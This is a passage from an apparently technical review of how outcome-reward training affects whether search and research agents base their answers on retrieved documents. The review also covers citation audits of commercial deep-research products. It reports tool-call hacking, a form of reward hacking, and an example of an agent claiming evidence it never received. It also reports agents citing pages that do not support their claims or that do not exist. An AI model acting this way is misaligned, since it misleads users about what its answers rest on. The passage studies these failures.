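| NQ, 7 billion | 0.352 | 0.417 | 6.1% | 4.6% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA, 3 billion | 0.238 | 0.267 | 8.5% | 5.8% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA, 7 billion | 0.274 | 0.422 | 7.9% | 5.0% |

By this measure, outcome training did not reduce the agents' dependence on the documents. The share of unchanged answers was already small before training, and it fell in all four comparisons.

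The fall in the share of unchanged answers does not show that training made the agents more dependent on the documents either, because each agent is tested on its own correct answers. On a sample of 600 NQ questions, prompted search answered about 19% correctly after a search, and Search-R1 about 28%. Multiplying these rates by the unchanged shares at 3 billion parameters gives about 1.3% and 1.4% of all questions. So the number of unchanged answers stayed about the same, and their share fell because Search-R1 had more correct answers. The extra correct answers probably came from questions the model could not answer from memory and needed the documents to get right.

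Replacing a fact in the documents can also lower the share of unchanged answers without the model following the documents, because an edited passage might confuse it into giving an answer that is neither the original nor the planted one. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this. They do not publish how often the answers followed the planted fact, but it can be estimated from their combined score, which gives 1 for following the planted fact, 0.6 for another answer and 0.3 for an unchanged one. Correct answers given without searching also score 1. The 3-billion-parameter Search-R1 scored 0.917 on NQ. If a quarter of its correct answers came without a search, as in the 600-question sample, about three-quarters of the rest followed the planted fact.

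Another result from Cheng and colleagues points the other way. On 1,024 questions from 2WikiMultiHopQA, they averaged the same scores over correct trajectories with a search, and Search-R1 scored 0.534 against 0.608 for prompted search. If $i$ is the unchanged share and no answer followed the planted fact, the average would be

$$0.6(1 - i) + 0.3i = 0.6 - 0.3i.$$

An average of 0.534 then requires $i = 0.22$, or higher if any answers did follow the planted fact. So at least 22% of Search-R1's answers must have stayed the same on these questions, compared with the published 5.8% for the whole question set. Under Cheng and colleagues' definitions, the two results are compatible only if these 1,024 questions are very unusual. The 2WikiMultiHopQA figures are therefore in doubt, and the NQ figures are the safer evidence.

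### Why deletion gives a different answer

Cheng and colleagues deleted the documents from one pool of 3,663 correct NQ trajectories from a 3-billion-parameter model, and 1,648 answers (45%) stayed the same. The trajectories come from an audit of their own method, so the 45% is not a rate for Search-R1. It is still far above the 5% to 7% in the replacement test on the same question set.

The gap makes sense because the two tests measure different things. When the documents are removed, a model can still answer from memory or from its earlier reasoning. When the documents contain a false fact that conflicts with the model's memory, its answer usually follows the documents. A model that behaves this way would show low dependence on its documents in the deletion test and high dependence in the replacement test.

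*EchoSpec* planted copies of false claims among the search results, and its findings also suggest that agents defer to what they retrieve. On multi-hop questions that Search-R1 had answered correctly, it switched to the planted answer in 48% of cases when one copy of the false claim was added and in 66% when eight were added. The 7-billion-parameter model that Search-R1 started from switched in 61% of cases with eight copies. The original evidence stayed in the corpus throughout. Eight copies of a true claim raised accuracy across the tested models from 17–26% to 48–57%.

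This suggests that outcome training made the agent slightly more likely to accept an answer from its documents, whether or not it was true. Search-R1 also searched less when copies of a claim were present, averaging about 1.9 searches per question instead of 2.49, whether the claim was true or false. An agent that stops at the first passage with an answer depends heavily on its documents, but not in a way a user would want.

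Deleting the evidence from the corpus had a much weaker effect. When the prompt allowed Search-R1 to decline, it declined 36.6% of the time after the deletion and 30.2% with the evidence intact. Outcome-trained agents therefore seem to react strongly when a document contains a different answer, but only weakly when the documents contain no answer.

### How this fits with a falling supported share

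In Liu and colleagues' study, the 3-billion-parameter agent's supported share fell on MuSiQue and Bamboogle but rose on NQ and 2WikiMultiHopQA, the datasets used in the replacement test. The drop is therefore consistent with the replacement test's result, and both could hold even on the same questions, because the test can only alter a fact that the retrieved documents contain.

On MuSiQue, for example, most of the correct answers that the agent gained in training were missing from the documents. Suppose that a replacement test on its supported answers found 7% unchanged before training and 5% after. The agent would appear to depend more on the documents, even though the number of correct answers that the documents did not contain had more than tripled. A replacement test cannot cover those answers, which are like the one in *missing*.

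The published figures suggest that Cheng and colleagues left such trajectories out. If they had included them unedited, most of the answers would have stayed the same and counted as unchanged. In Liu and colleagues' study, about 45% of correct answers on 2WikiMultiHopQA were not in the retrieved documents, while the unchanged shares in the table are only 5% to 9%. The two teams trained different agents, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

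The unchanged share covers only correct answers given after a search, and probably only those where the retrieved documents contained the answer. It leaves out answers given directly from memory, so a share of 5% does not mean that 95% of an agent's correct answers depend on its documents.

### Blanking the search results

In *Proof-of-Use*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025) describe a failure they call tool-call hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward by making properly formatted searches and giving correct answers, but its reasoning and actions do not depend on what the searches return. They treat it as a form of reward hacking, in which a model exploits a gap between what the reward measures and what its designers wanted.

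Tool-call hacking is defined by whether answers depend on what the tools return, but Ma and colleagues also count relying on one tool almost regardless of the task as a sign of it. They retrained DeepResearcher, an agent trained by reinforcement learning on the live web, with an extra source of information. It then made 94.6% of its calls to web search and only 3.2% to the tool that opens web pages. This is a poor way to research a question, but it does not show that the answers were independent of the search results.

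Their blanking test checks more directly whether an agent depends on the documents. They replaced the text of search results with the single word "content" but kept the surrounding structure. In the example they print, DeepResearcher reasoned that it had found the information and would check something else. Their own agent reported that the result contained nothing relevant and that it would try another tool.

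Ma and colleagues compare one reasoning step from each agent, with placeholders where the subject of the search would be. They write that the behaviour is consistent across queries and steps, but they do not report how many trajectories they examined or how often DeepResearcher failed. The example shows that the failure can occur, but only their description supports the claim that it is common.

Even a high rate would need careful interpretation, because the format they trained their agent to use requires it to start each block of reasoning by judging whether the last result was helpful. This always gives the agent an obvious place to say that the result was empty, and DeepResearcher has no such step. The example shows an agent claiming evidence it did not have, which is a failure of accurate reporting. But the test as printed stops before the final answer, so it doesn't show whether the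 agent would have given the same answer with real search results.

### Altered text as unusual input

A model may react to an edited document because the text looks odd, even if it did not rely on the fact that changed. For example, a passage where a famous architect's birthplace conflicts with the surrounding details, or a one-word search result, is unlike most text the model was trained on. To distinguish this reaction from reliance on the fact, researchers need a control edit that changes the wording but not the meaning.

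*Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) tests its trained agent on paraphrases, which should not change the agent's answer. The agent responded correctly to 92.21% of them. Its failure rate of about 8% is larger than most of the shares of unchanged answers that Cheng and colleagues report. If the replacement test had a similar failure rate, some answers would change for reasons other than dependence on the documents.

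The same agent responded correctly to only 69.36% of edits that did change the meaning, such as deleting evidence or changing values or relations. In one example, the researchers removed a passage that gave the birthplace of a museum's founder. The agent had previously named the city, but now it answered that the evidence identified the founder but not her birthplace. This response is ideal for a user who wants a supported answer. The researchers present the example as an illustration, not as evidence of how often the agent behaves this way.

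Removing the documents also shortens the context, which may itself affect the model. *IG-Search* (2026) offers indirect evidence of this. Its training reward compares the retrieved documents with a substitute context. Agents averaged 0.430 exact match when the substitute was random documents and 0.403 when it was empty, a difference the researchers attribute to the mismatch in length. If they are right, replacing the documents with irrelevant passages of similar length would be a fairer test than deleting them.

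*EchoSpec* avoids some of these problems by planting true and false claims that are worded identically except for the answer. A simple classifier based on word frequencies could only weakly tell them apart. The true claims raised accuracy and the false ones lowered it. Odd wording cannot explain this difference, so the agents were responding to what the planted text claimed.

### Different versions of Search-R1

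Comparisons between papers are also limited because researchers train their own copies of Search-R1, which perform differently. Cheng and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter version scored 0.417 on NQ, compared with 0.480 for the original. Their version starts from the instruction-tuned model, and its reward adds a bonus of 0.5 for answering correctly without searching, which the original reward does not include. The bonus could have encouraged the agent to answer from memory, but in the 600-question sample the agent gave about as many correct direct answers as prompted search (9% and 10%).

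The starting model alone can make a large difference. On 512 NQ questions, Ma and colleagues found that Search-R1 had an F1 score of 45.4 when trained from a base model and 33.1 when trained from an instruction-tuned model. F1 gives partial credit for overlapping words.

The two studies differ even more on the effect of training. On 2WikiMultiHopQA at 3 billion parameters, exact match rose by about 24 points in Liu and colleagues' study but by only about three in Cheng and colleagues'. Because training hardly changed the second agent's accuracy, its low unchanged share is weak evidence about how more effective outcome training affects dependence on the documents. The 7-billion-parameter agent is a better test because its exact match on the same dataset rose from 27.4% to 42.2%. Its unchanged share fell from 7.9% to 5.0%.

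## Why does a reward for correct answers not teach an agent to support them?

An outcome reward gives a correct answer the same score whether or not the retrieved documents support it. The reward may still teach agents to look for evidence, because an agent that has read the answer in a document is more likely to get it right. How well they learn this depends on how the training algorithm uses rewards to update the model and on how much reward an agent can get without evidence.

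### Credit relative to the group

Liu and colleagues trained their 3-billion-parameter agent with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The model makes several attempts at each question, five in their recipe, and the algorithm scores each attempt against the others. If $R_i$ is the reward for attempt $i$, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group, the credit for the attempt is

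$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}.$$

Every token that the model wrote in the attempt gets this same credit, whether it belongs to the reasoning, a search query or the answer. Apart from some safeguards that limit the size of each step, the update to the model's parameters $\theta$ is proportional to

$$\sum_i \hat{A}_i \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{i,t}),$$

where $y_{i,t}$ is the $t$-th token that the model wrote in attempt $i$ and $\pi_\theta(y_{i,t})$ is the probability it gave that token. Positive credit makes all the tokens in an attempt more likely, and negative credit makes them all less likely. If a query finds exactly the right passage and the model then misreads it, the update makes the query less likely too.

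When every attempt in a group earns the same reward, all the credits are zero and the model learns nothing from the question. A question that the model always answers correctly from memory therefore neither encourages nor discourages searching. At the end of Liu and colleagues' outcome training, every attempt earned the same reward in about 75% of groups.

### The grounding gap

Suppose that the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and that a share $p$ of the $n$ attempts in a group are hits under the containment test. Let $a$ be the accuracy of the hits and $b$ the accuracy of the other attempts, the misses. Liu and colleagues call the difference $\Delta = a - b$ the grounding gap, and prove that the hits' credits add up to

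$$\sum_{\text{hits}} \hat{A}_i = \frac{n\,p\,(1-p)\,\Delta}{\sigma}.$$

To prove this, we sum the credits of the $np$ hits. Their average reward is $a$, so the sum is $np(a - \mu)/\sigma$. The group mean is $\mu = pa + (1-p)b$, so $a - \mu = (1-p)\Delta$. Credits in a group always sum to zero, so the misses' credits sum to the same amount with the opposite sign.

Finding the evidence thus earns credit only if the attempts that found it were right more often than those that did not. For example, an agent might make five attempts at the question of where the architect of the Sydney Opera House was born. In three of them, it retrieves the passage saying that the architect, Utzon, was born in Copenhagen and grew up in Aalborg. It answers "Copenhagen" in two of these, but in the third it misreads the passage and answers "Aalborg". In the other two attempts, it never finds the passage and answers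 from parametric memory. The table shows how the credit for finding the passage depends on whether those two answers are correct.

| Misses that are correct | Group mean | Credit for each correct attempt | Credit for each wrong attempt | Total credit for the three hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.4 | +1.22 | −0.82 | +1.63 |
| One | 0.6 | +0.82 | −1.22 | +0.41 |
| Both | 0.8 | +0.50 | −2.00 | −1.00 |

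The three attempts that found the passage are the same in every row. When one of the attempts that missed it guesses the right answer, the total credit of those three falls to a quarter of what it was. When two answer correctly from memory, the total is negative, and the attempts that found no evidence receive +1.00 between them. The attempt that misread the passage now has a credit of −2.00 on every token, including those of the query that found the passage. This outweighs the +0.50 for each of the two attempts that found the passage and answered correctly.

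The gap can shrink because the model remembers more, which raises $b$, or because it misuses what it finds, which lowers $a$. Either change weakens the reward's incentive to search for evidence.

### What the identity leaves out

The formula is an identity, so it holds for any way of splitting a group in two, even if $p$ were the share of attempts longer than 200 words. Whether it explains how agents behave depends on how large the gap is in real groups.

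Liu and colleagues' overall figures suggest that this gap is usually large. Averaged over the seven question sets, their outcome-trained 3-billion-parameter agent answered about 66% of questions correctly after a hit and about 13% without one. The gap within a single group is probably smaller, because the averages mix hard questions with easy ones, on which agents tend both to find the evidence and to answer correctly. Still, the credit probably favours finding evidence on most questions where the attempts differ. This fits the rise in hit rate on NQ and HotpotQA, the two sets the agent was trained on.

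The falls in the hit rate on MuSiQue and Bamboogle are harder to explain this way. Liu and colleagues describe them as consistent with the identity, but those questions appeared only in testing, so the agent was never rewarded on them. The overall gap on Bamboogle was also about 43 points both before and after training. If a shrinking gap caused the falls, it must have changed the agent's behavior on the training questions, and that change must have carried over to the test sets even though the hit rate on the training sets rose.

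The identity also adds up credits, whereas the model learns from the full gradient. Two attempts with equal credit can change the model by different amounts, because one has more tokens or contains choices the model was less sure of. A negative total for the hits therefore makes it likely, but not certain, that the update discourages searches that find the evidence. (Their actual reward also includes a term for correct formatting. The identity then uses the covariance between hits and rewards within the group in place of $p(1-p)\Delta$.)

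Liu and colleagues took four versions of the agent, from before training to step 900, and had each make five attempts at 100 questions from every test set. They counted the tokens in searches up to the first one that found the answer, and measured what share of these tokens were in attempts that ended with a wrong answer or none. Outcome training would count against these searches although they found the answer. The share was highest before training, at 51%, and lowest at step 900, at 38%, so this problem became smaller as the agent learned to use its documents.

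The opposite error grew from 33% of the tokens in correct attempts before training to 40% at step 900, counting tokens in searches after the first hit and in attempts with no hit. Attempts with no hit made up only about 9% to 11% of the tokens, so most of the misplaced credit went to searches after the first hit. Some of those searches may have been useful, since a multi-hop question can require another search after the answer's text has appeared. The counts also seem to include attempts from groups with identical rewards, which received no credit, so they are only a rough guide to what the agent learned from.

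### Guessing when the search finds nothing

An agent that finds no evidence can answer anyway or decline to answer. Let $q$ be the probability that its guess is right. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, guessing earns $q$ on average and declining earns 0, so guessing is never worse. If declining earns a reward $r$ between 0 and 1, guessing pays only when

$$q > r.$$

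*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang et al., 2025) makes the same argument for GRPO in question answering with supplied documents. Its example is a group of two attempts, one that declines to answer and one that gives a wrong answer. A binary reward of +1 for a correct answer and −1 for everything else gives both attempts −1, so neither receives any credit and training does not favor declining. The paper's ternary reward gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer, so in the same group declining receives a credit of +1 and the wrong answer receives −1.

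Under the binary reward, declining receives the same negative credit as a wrong answer if the group also contains a correct answer. Declining can therefore never gain credit, while a guess sometimes does. This would explain why declining became so rare under Search-R1's training in *EchoSpec*. Under the ternary reward, declining gains credit when the other attempts in the group are wrong and tends to lose it when some are correct. Wei and colleagues observed both effects during training.

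Adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying every reward by the same positive number, does not change the credits in GRPO. The ternary reward is therefore equivalent to giving 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for declining and 0 for a wrong answer, so guessing earns more on average than declining when the chance of being right is above 0.5. Wei and colleagues also tried rewards of −0.5 and +0.5 for declining, which move this threshold to 0.25 and 0.75. On CRAG, the question-answering benchmark they trained on, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model declined 15.4% of questions with the threshold at 0.25, 24.0% at 0.5 and 33.7% at 0.75. The share it answered wrongly fell from 26.9% to 19.4% and then 15.8%.

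### Training agents to decline

Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, applied the idea to search agents. They first trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 5,000 successful trajectories from a stronger model. They then trained it with GRPO, using 16 attempts per question on 5,000 questions from 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue, after removing questions that the model always or never got right. The prompt allowed the agent to answer "not enough information".

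A fixed reward for declining worked poorly. When the researchers skipped the example trajectories and trained the original model directly, a reward of only 0.05 for declining led it to decline 99.9% of questions. By the rule above, it should have guessed whenever it had more than a 5% chance of being right. The model probably declined so often because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If one attempt out of 16 declines and the other 15 are wrong, declining receives a credit of 3.87 whether its reward is 0.05 or 1, the same as a lone correct answer would receive. Declining is also much easier to learn than searching successfully, and once nearly every attempt declines, the rewards within a group barely differ, so the model has little to learn from.

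Zhang and colleagues therefore adjust the reward for declining to each question. They estimate the agent's success rate $p$ on the question with a model trained without a reward for declining, raise it to at least 0.05, and set the basic reward for declining to

$$r = 1 - p^{\gamma}.$$

The courage factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1, and lower values encourage the agent to answer. With a success rate of 0.2, declining earns a reward of 0.80 when $\gamma = 1$ and about 0.28 when $\gamma = 0.2$. If the estimated success rates are right, answering has a higher expected reward than declining when the success rate is above one half for $\gamma = 1$, or above about one quarter for $\gamma = 0.2$. A further correction lowers the reward when the agent declines more often than expected from the estimates, and raises it when the agent declines too rarely.

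The table compares these results with those of Wei and colleagues for supplied documents, which are averages over CRAG, NQ, HotpotQA and MuSiQue. The results for Zhang and colleagues' search agent are averages over HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue. All figures are percentages of questions.

| Setting | Reward for declining, where correct = 1 and wrong = 0 | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
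| Llama 3.1 8B, supplied documents | no training | 37.7 | 54.1 | 8.2 |
| | 0 | 52.2 | 47.7 | 0.1 |
| | 0.5 | 44.4 | 18.8 | 36.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, supplied documents | no training | 38.6 | 46.5 | 14.9 |
| | 0 | 47.9 | 50.1 | 2.0 |
| | 0.5 | 37.6 | 14.6 | 47.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B search agent | 0 | 55.2 | 43.6 | 1.2 |
| | 0.4 | 46.9 | 19.3 | 33.8 |
| | adjusted to the question, $\gamma = 0.2$ | 52.9 | 27.9 | 19.2 |

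The models almost always answered when they got no reward for declining. A fixed reward for declining reduced wrong answers by more than half but lowered accuracy by about 8 to 10 points. The adjusted reward lowered the search agent's accuracy by only 2.3 points, while its wrong answers fell from about 44 to 28 per 100 questions. Its precision, the share of its attempted answers that were correct, rose from 0.559 to 0.662.

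Adding unanswerable questions to the training data had much less predictable effects. When they made up 30% of the training questions, the agent that started from example trajectories still declined only 1.8% of the test questions, while the one trained directly declined 52.2%.

Zhang and colleagues rewarded all their agents for citing the documents needed for the answer, so even the baseline with no reward for declining was not trained on correct answers alone. That baseline still declined to answer only 1.2% of the time, so the citation reward did not by itself stop it from answering when it was likely to be wrong.

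Rewarding an agent for declining to answer makes its decision depend on its confidence rather than on the evidence it retrieved. In the trajectory *missing*, a model that is 90% sure from memory that Utzon was born in Copenhagen would still earn more by answering than by declining under every threshold in these studies. The measures in the table compare answers with reference answers, so they would not show whether the retrieved documents supported a correct answer.

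### Outcome-only and gated training in medicine

*MedAgent-R1* tests more directly whether the reward affects support. Chen and colleagues started from the 7-billion-parameter model that they had trained on filtered example trajectories, and trained two versions of it further with different rewards. One version was rewarded only for correct answers. The other had a gated reward, which gives no credit for a correct answer unless every claim in the agent's evidence summary is supported by a document it cites. Both used GRPO with eight attempts per question, and the results are averages over three training runs.

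The gated version's reward is

$$R = r_{\text{acc}} \cdot \mathbb{1}[r_{\text{faith}} > 0] + 0.2\,r_{\text{valid}} + 0.5\,r_{\text{faith}} + 0.1\,r_{\text{concise}}.$$

Here $r_{\text{acc}}$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. For each claim, an entailment model estimates the probability that a cited document supports it. If every claim's probability is above 0.7, $r_{\text{faith}}$ is the average of these probabilities. If any claim has a lower probability or no citation, $r_{\text{faith}}$ is −0.5. $\mathbb{1}[r_{\text{faith}} > 0]$ is 1 when the claims pass this check and 0 otherwise. The other two terms reward searches that return relevant documents and penalise the number of searches, so that the agent cannot pass the check by collecting many documents to cite.

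In one pair of trajectories, both agents were asked for the best first treatment for a man with diabetes and a previous heart attack, and both correctly answered metformin with empagliflozin. The outcome-only agent searched once, found a guideline, and filled in a trial result, which it overstated, and a kidney-function limit from memory without citing anything. The gated agent made three searches and cited a document for each claim. An outcome reward gives both trajectories a reward of 1. If all the searches were relevant and the supported claims scored 0.9 on average, the gated reward would be about 1.6 for the gated agent and −0.06 for the outcome-only agent.

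The table compares the gated version with the other two. GPT-5.5 was again the judge, and claims without a citation count as unsupported. Coverage measures how closely the claims match those that physicians thought a good summary should contain, with 100 being a perfect match. The last two columns come from a test in which the researchers replaced the retrieved documents with documents for other questions, or with a note that the search had found nothing.

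| Version | Accuracy | Unsupported claims | Coverage | Accuracy with irrelevant documents | Accuracy with no documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 69.6% | 16.5% | 65.1 | 61.3% | 57.9% |
| Outcome reward only | 74.6% | 31.8% | 58.7 | 69.4% | 67.8% |
| Gated reward | 75.1% | 4.7% | 82.6 | 58.5% | 54.6% |

Gated training cut the share of unsupported claims by more than two-thirds, with almost the same accuracy as outcome-only training. On 1,000 patient consultations from HealthBench, an evaluation of medical advice, outcome-only training raised the accuracy score by 9.5 points but the safety score by only 0.8, which is within chance variation. The model with gated training scored 13.2 points higher on safety than the model with outcome-only training.

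The judge's verdicts seem reliable enough for differences this large. With Gemini 3.1 Pro as a second judge, the three shares of unsupported claims were 17.2%, 32.5% and 5.2%. Two physicians also checked 300 claims that had citations, and found 29.9% unsupported for the outcome-only version and 5.2% for the gated one. The sample deliberately included extra claims that the judge had rejected, so these percentages are not estimates of the overall rates. But since every sampled claim had a citation, missing citations don't explain all of the outcome-only agent's unsupported claims. The physicians accepted more claims that needed a small medical inference than GPT-5.5 did, so the automatic rates are probably a little too high.

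The last two columns suggest that outcome-only training also made answers depend less on the documents. Training raised accuracy by 9.9 points without documents but by only 4.9 points with them, so most of what the agent learned seems to help it answer without reading. The size of the drops is less certain. Chen and colleagues say the test covered 800 questions, but its accuracies with normal documents are identical to the averages over all four complete benchmarks, and some of them cannot be averages of three runs on 800 questions. If the 800 questions were easier or harder than the full sets, all the drops would be off by several points. The comparison between versions with no documents does not have this problem.

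The drop in the gated version's accuracy without documents also has two possible causes. The model may have lost knowledge, or it may have learned to avoid claims it cannot cite, which would lower its score on multiple-choice questions where wrong guesses are not penalized.

These results are compatible with Cheng and colleagues' finding that outcome-trained agents usually changed their answers when a false fact replaced the correct one. An agent can follow a document that contradicts its memory and still do well when the documents are useless.

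### Is the reward the cause?

The two versions of *MedAgent-R1* started from the same model and used the same questions, search tools and prompt, so the difference between 31.8% and 4.7% can be attributed to the rewards. It is less clear why the outcome-only version became worse than its starting point. The reward may have actively favoured answering from memory, or the agent may have gradually lost a habit from its earlier training that was no longer reinforced. Chen and colleagues favour the first explanation. Their support score fell steadily during outcome-only training as accuracy rose, but this would be expected under either explanation. In both cases, the agent's answers became less supported because the reward did not depend on support.

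When Chen and colleagues removed the gate from the reward but kept the separate bonus for supported claims, 12.8% of claims were unsupported. When they removed both but kept the terms for relevant and efficient searching, the share was 28.5%, close to the outcome-only result. Rewarding good searches therefore did little to make the agent base its claims on what it found.

Chen and colleagues found the same problem when they repeated the 7-billion-parameter comparison with a 14-billion-parameter version. The share of unsupported claims rose from 15.2% to 30.5% under the outcome reward and fell to 4.3% under the gated one. Liu and colleagues' results suggest that size matters more, since the supported share fell on two question sets at 3 billion parameters but on none at 30 billion. Their larger model was also newer and used a different variant of the training algorithm, so size may not be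 the reason. The two studies also measure different things, and an agent's documents can contain the answer more often while its explanation of them becomes less accurate.

Poor search results cannot explain the difference between two versions of an agent that use the same search tools, unless one writes much worse queries. But weak retrieval can make the incentive problem worse. If no attempt in a group finds the evidence, training cannot favour finding it and can only reward correct guesses. This probably happened with many of the questions in *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* whose annotated evidence was missing from the corpus. The agent still answered about half of those questions correctly at least once, and each correct answer without evidence reinforced answering without support.

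All versions of *MedAgent-R1* used a prompt that required a citation for every claim, so the prompt cannot explain why they differ. It could affect how large the difference looks, because a claim without a citation counts as unsupported even if the agent had read it in a document. Across all the models tested, between 72% and 98% of claims had citations. If the outcome-only agent was at the lower end of that range, most of its unsupported claims lacked a citation. Liu and colleagues kept their prompt and search engine fixed in every run, so their comparisons do not show how much either matters. They found that the share of supported claims rose when they changed how credit is divided among tokens and kept the same outcome reward, which suggests that the reward's effect depends partly on the algorithm.

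The type of question may explain why the effect was so much larger in medicine than in Liu and colleagues' study, where the average supported share did not fall. Most of the medical questions are multiple choice, so a pure guess is often right, and the model already knew many of the answers. The outcome-only medical agent was only about five points more accurate with the right documents than with irrelevant ones. Liu and colleagues' agent was about 53 points more accurate on attempts whose documents contained the answer than on attempts whose documents did not. These are different measurements, but by the grounding-gap identity, an agent like the medical one would receive far less credit for finding evidence. Chen and colleagues likewise expect less fabrication on subjects such as rare diseases, where the model knows too little to answer without searching.

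## Are the cited reports of research agents supported by their sources?

Search-R1 runs a few searches on a fixed copy of Wikipedia and answers in a few words. A research agent browses the live web for many steps and writes a report with links to its sources. OpenAI, Google, Perplexity and other companies offer such agents, often under the name "deep research". One report can contain more than a hundred statements, and the sources may support only some of them.

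Most studies of research agents test finished products, or systems that connect existing language models to search tools. They do not train two versions of an agent with different rewards, as *MedAgent-R1* does. Their results therefore describe research agents in general and cannot show the effect of outcome rewards, even if a developer used them.

### Citation recall and citation precision

In 2023 Gao and colleagues released ALCE, a benchmark for language models that write text with citations. Researchers have since scored such text mainly with two measures:

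$$\text{citation recall} = \frac{\text{statements that their own citations support}}{\text{statements that need a citation}},$$

$$\text{citation precision} = \frac{\text{citations that support their statement}}{\text{all citations}}.$$

Studies differ in details such as how they treat a source that supports only half of a sentence. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) describes recall as the standard measure of citation quality.

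Suppose an agent writes a short report on the Sydney Opera House and lists three sources: a page about the building, a biography of Utzon and an article about his other work.

| Statement | Source cited | Sources that support it |
|---|---|---|
| Utzon designed the Sydney Opera House | Building page | Building page, biography |
| He was born in Copenhagen | Biography | Biography |
| He grew up in Aalborg | None | Biography |
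| He won the Pritzker Prize in 2003 | Article on other work | None |

Two of the four statements have a citation that supports them, so recall is 50%. Two of the three citations support their statement, so precision is 67%. Only one of the four statements has no support anywhere in the sources. The statement about Aalborg lowers recall because it has no citation, although the agent may well have read the fact in the biography.

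An agent can easily raise either measure. If it dropped the citation for the prize, precision would rise to 100% and recall would stay at 50%. If it attached all three sources to every statement, recall would rise to 75% but precision would fall to 33%. Neither measure tests evidence dependence.

### Audits of commercial agents

*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) put 303 questions to public search and research products. Of these, 168 were about contested issues, such as whether alternative energy can replace fossil fuels, and experts in various fields contributed the other 135. GPT-5 split each answer into statements and judged whether each listed source supported each statement.

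Their "citation accuracy" is citation precision computed from these pairs. They also report the share of relevant statements that no listed source supports, which would be 25% in the opera house example. The results are from August 2025.

| Product | Citation accuracy | Relevant statements without support | Citations per statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, deep research | 79.1% | 12.5% | 1.4 |
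| You.com, deep research | 72.3% | 74.6% | 0.8 |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 62.1% | 90.2% | 0.3 |
| Perplexity, deep research | 58.0% | 97.5% | 0.2 |
| Gemini, deep research | 50.3% | 53.6% | 0.2 |
| GPT-5, ordinary web search | 31.4% | 58.9% | 0.4 |

Between a fifth and a half of the research products' citations did not support the statements they were attached to. The figure for Gemini is uncertain, because the paper's text gives 40.3% instead of 50.3%.

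The high shares of unsupported statements cover only a small part of each report, because the measure counts only statements that GPT-5 judged relevant to the question, which were 23% of Perplexity's and 12% of Gemini's. On the published averages, a Perplexity report has about 3.5 accurate citations but only about 0.2 relevant statements with any support, so nearly all of its accurate citations must belong to statements that GPT-5 judged irrelevant. For GPT-5's own research mode, the share of relevant statements, the share of necessary sources and the share of possible accurate citations are all exactly 87.5%, and the unsupported share is exactly the remaining 12.5%. These measures have different denominators, so a copying error is more likely than a coincidence. The citation accuracy figures are safer to rely on.

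The evaluation by Narayanan Venkit and colleagues also has weaknesses. GPT-5's verdicts had a correlation of only 0.62 with human labels on 100 statement-source pairs. Judging each source separately also penalises statements that need facts from two sources. The evaluation excluded the roughly 15% of links that the software could not open.

Other audits have found higher accuracy. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites results from the FACT evaluation framework, in which citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. It also cites DRACO, a set of 100 tasks drawn from real use of Perplexity, on which the best system scored 65% for citation quality. These audits used different questions and scoring rules, so differences between their results do not show that any product improved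 or declined.

### Working links and unsupported claims

A working link can lead to a relevant page that does not support the claim. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens by running 14 language models inside the same research agent. The researchers built that agent themselves, so the scores do not apply to the model developers' own research products. Software extracted each cited claim from the reports and fetched the linked page. A language model then judged whether the page was relevant and whether it supported the claim.

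For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and 81% to 96% of the linked pages were relevant, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims. For GPT-5.4, 100.0% of links worked and 93.7% led to relevant pages, but the pages supported only 47.7% of its claims. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest share of supported claims, at 76.8%.

The scoring was strict, and a claim failed if the page contradicted it, did not mention it or left the matter uncertain. The software also assigned a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, so a sentence could fail against a source the agent never meant to cite for it. The true rate of support is probably somewhat higher, although the gap between relevance and support is too large to come from this citation rule alone.

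Onweller and colleagues then varied how many times the agent could call its tools. GPT-5.4's pass rate fell from 78.6% with two calls to 45.9% with ten and 16.7% with 150. Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 80.0% with two calls to 57.9% with 150. Links worked and pages were relevant at least 92% of the time throughout. The researchers attribute the decline to information overload, but agents with more material may also write more specific claims, which are easier to get wrong. The percentages with two calls are consistent with samples as small as 14 claims, so the direction of the trend is more certain than its size.

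In medicine as well, checking only that a source exists misses most faulty citations. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) examined 4,863 citations by biomedical agents and found that the agents had invented about 35 of the identifiers, or 0.7%. Of the real citations, 15.9% pointed to a paper that did not support the claim. GLM-5.1, the main judge, read only titles and abstracts, so it could reject a claim that the body of the paper supports. It was also one of the audited models and invented identifiers most often. Its output attributed many of them to "training knowledge".

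*Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), a test on financial research, describes two different citation failures. One agent wrote that the UK competition authority closed its Amazon investigation in February 2024, but the official case page it cited gives the date as 3 November. Another gave the correct price for Synopsys's acquisition of Ansys, $35 billion, but cited a page that had apparently never existed. The paper estimates that readers cannot verify 10% to 20% of claims from their citations.

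### Errors during the research

A finished report does not show whether the agent lacked evidence or lost track of it. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (Zhan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces DeepHalluBench, which examines the whole run. It treats a run as repeated rounds of planning, searching and summarising. It splits the plans into single actions, the summaries and final report into single claims, and the user's question into separate conditions. For commercial products, the researchers reconstructed the rounds from what the web page displayed, which may not be everything the agent did.

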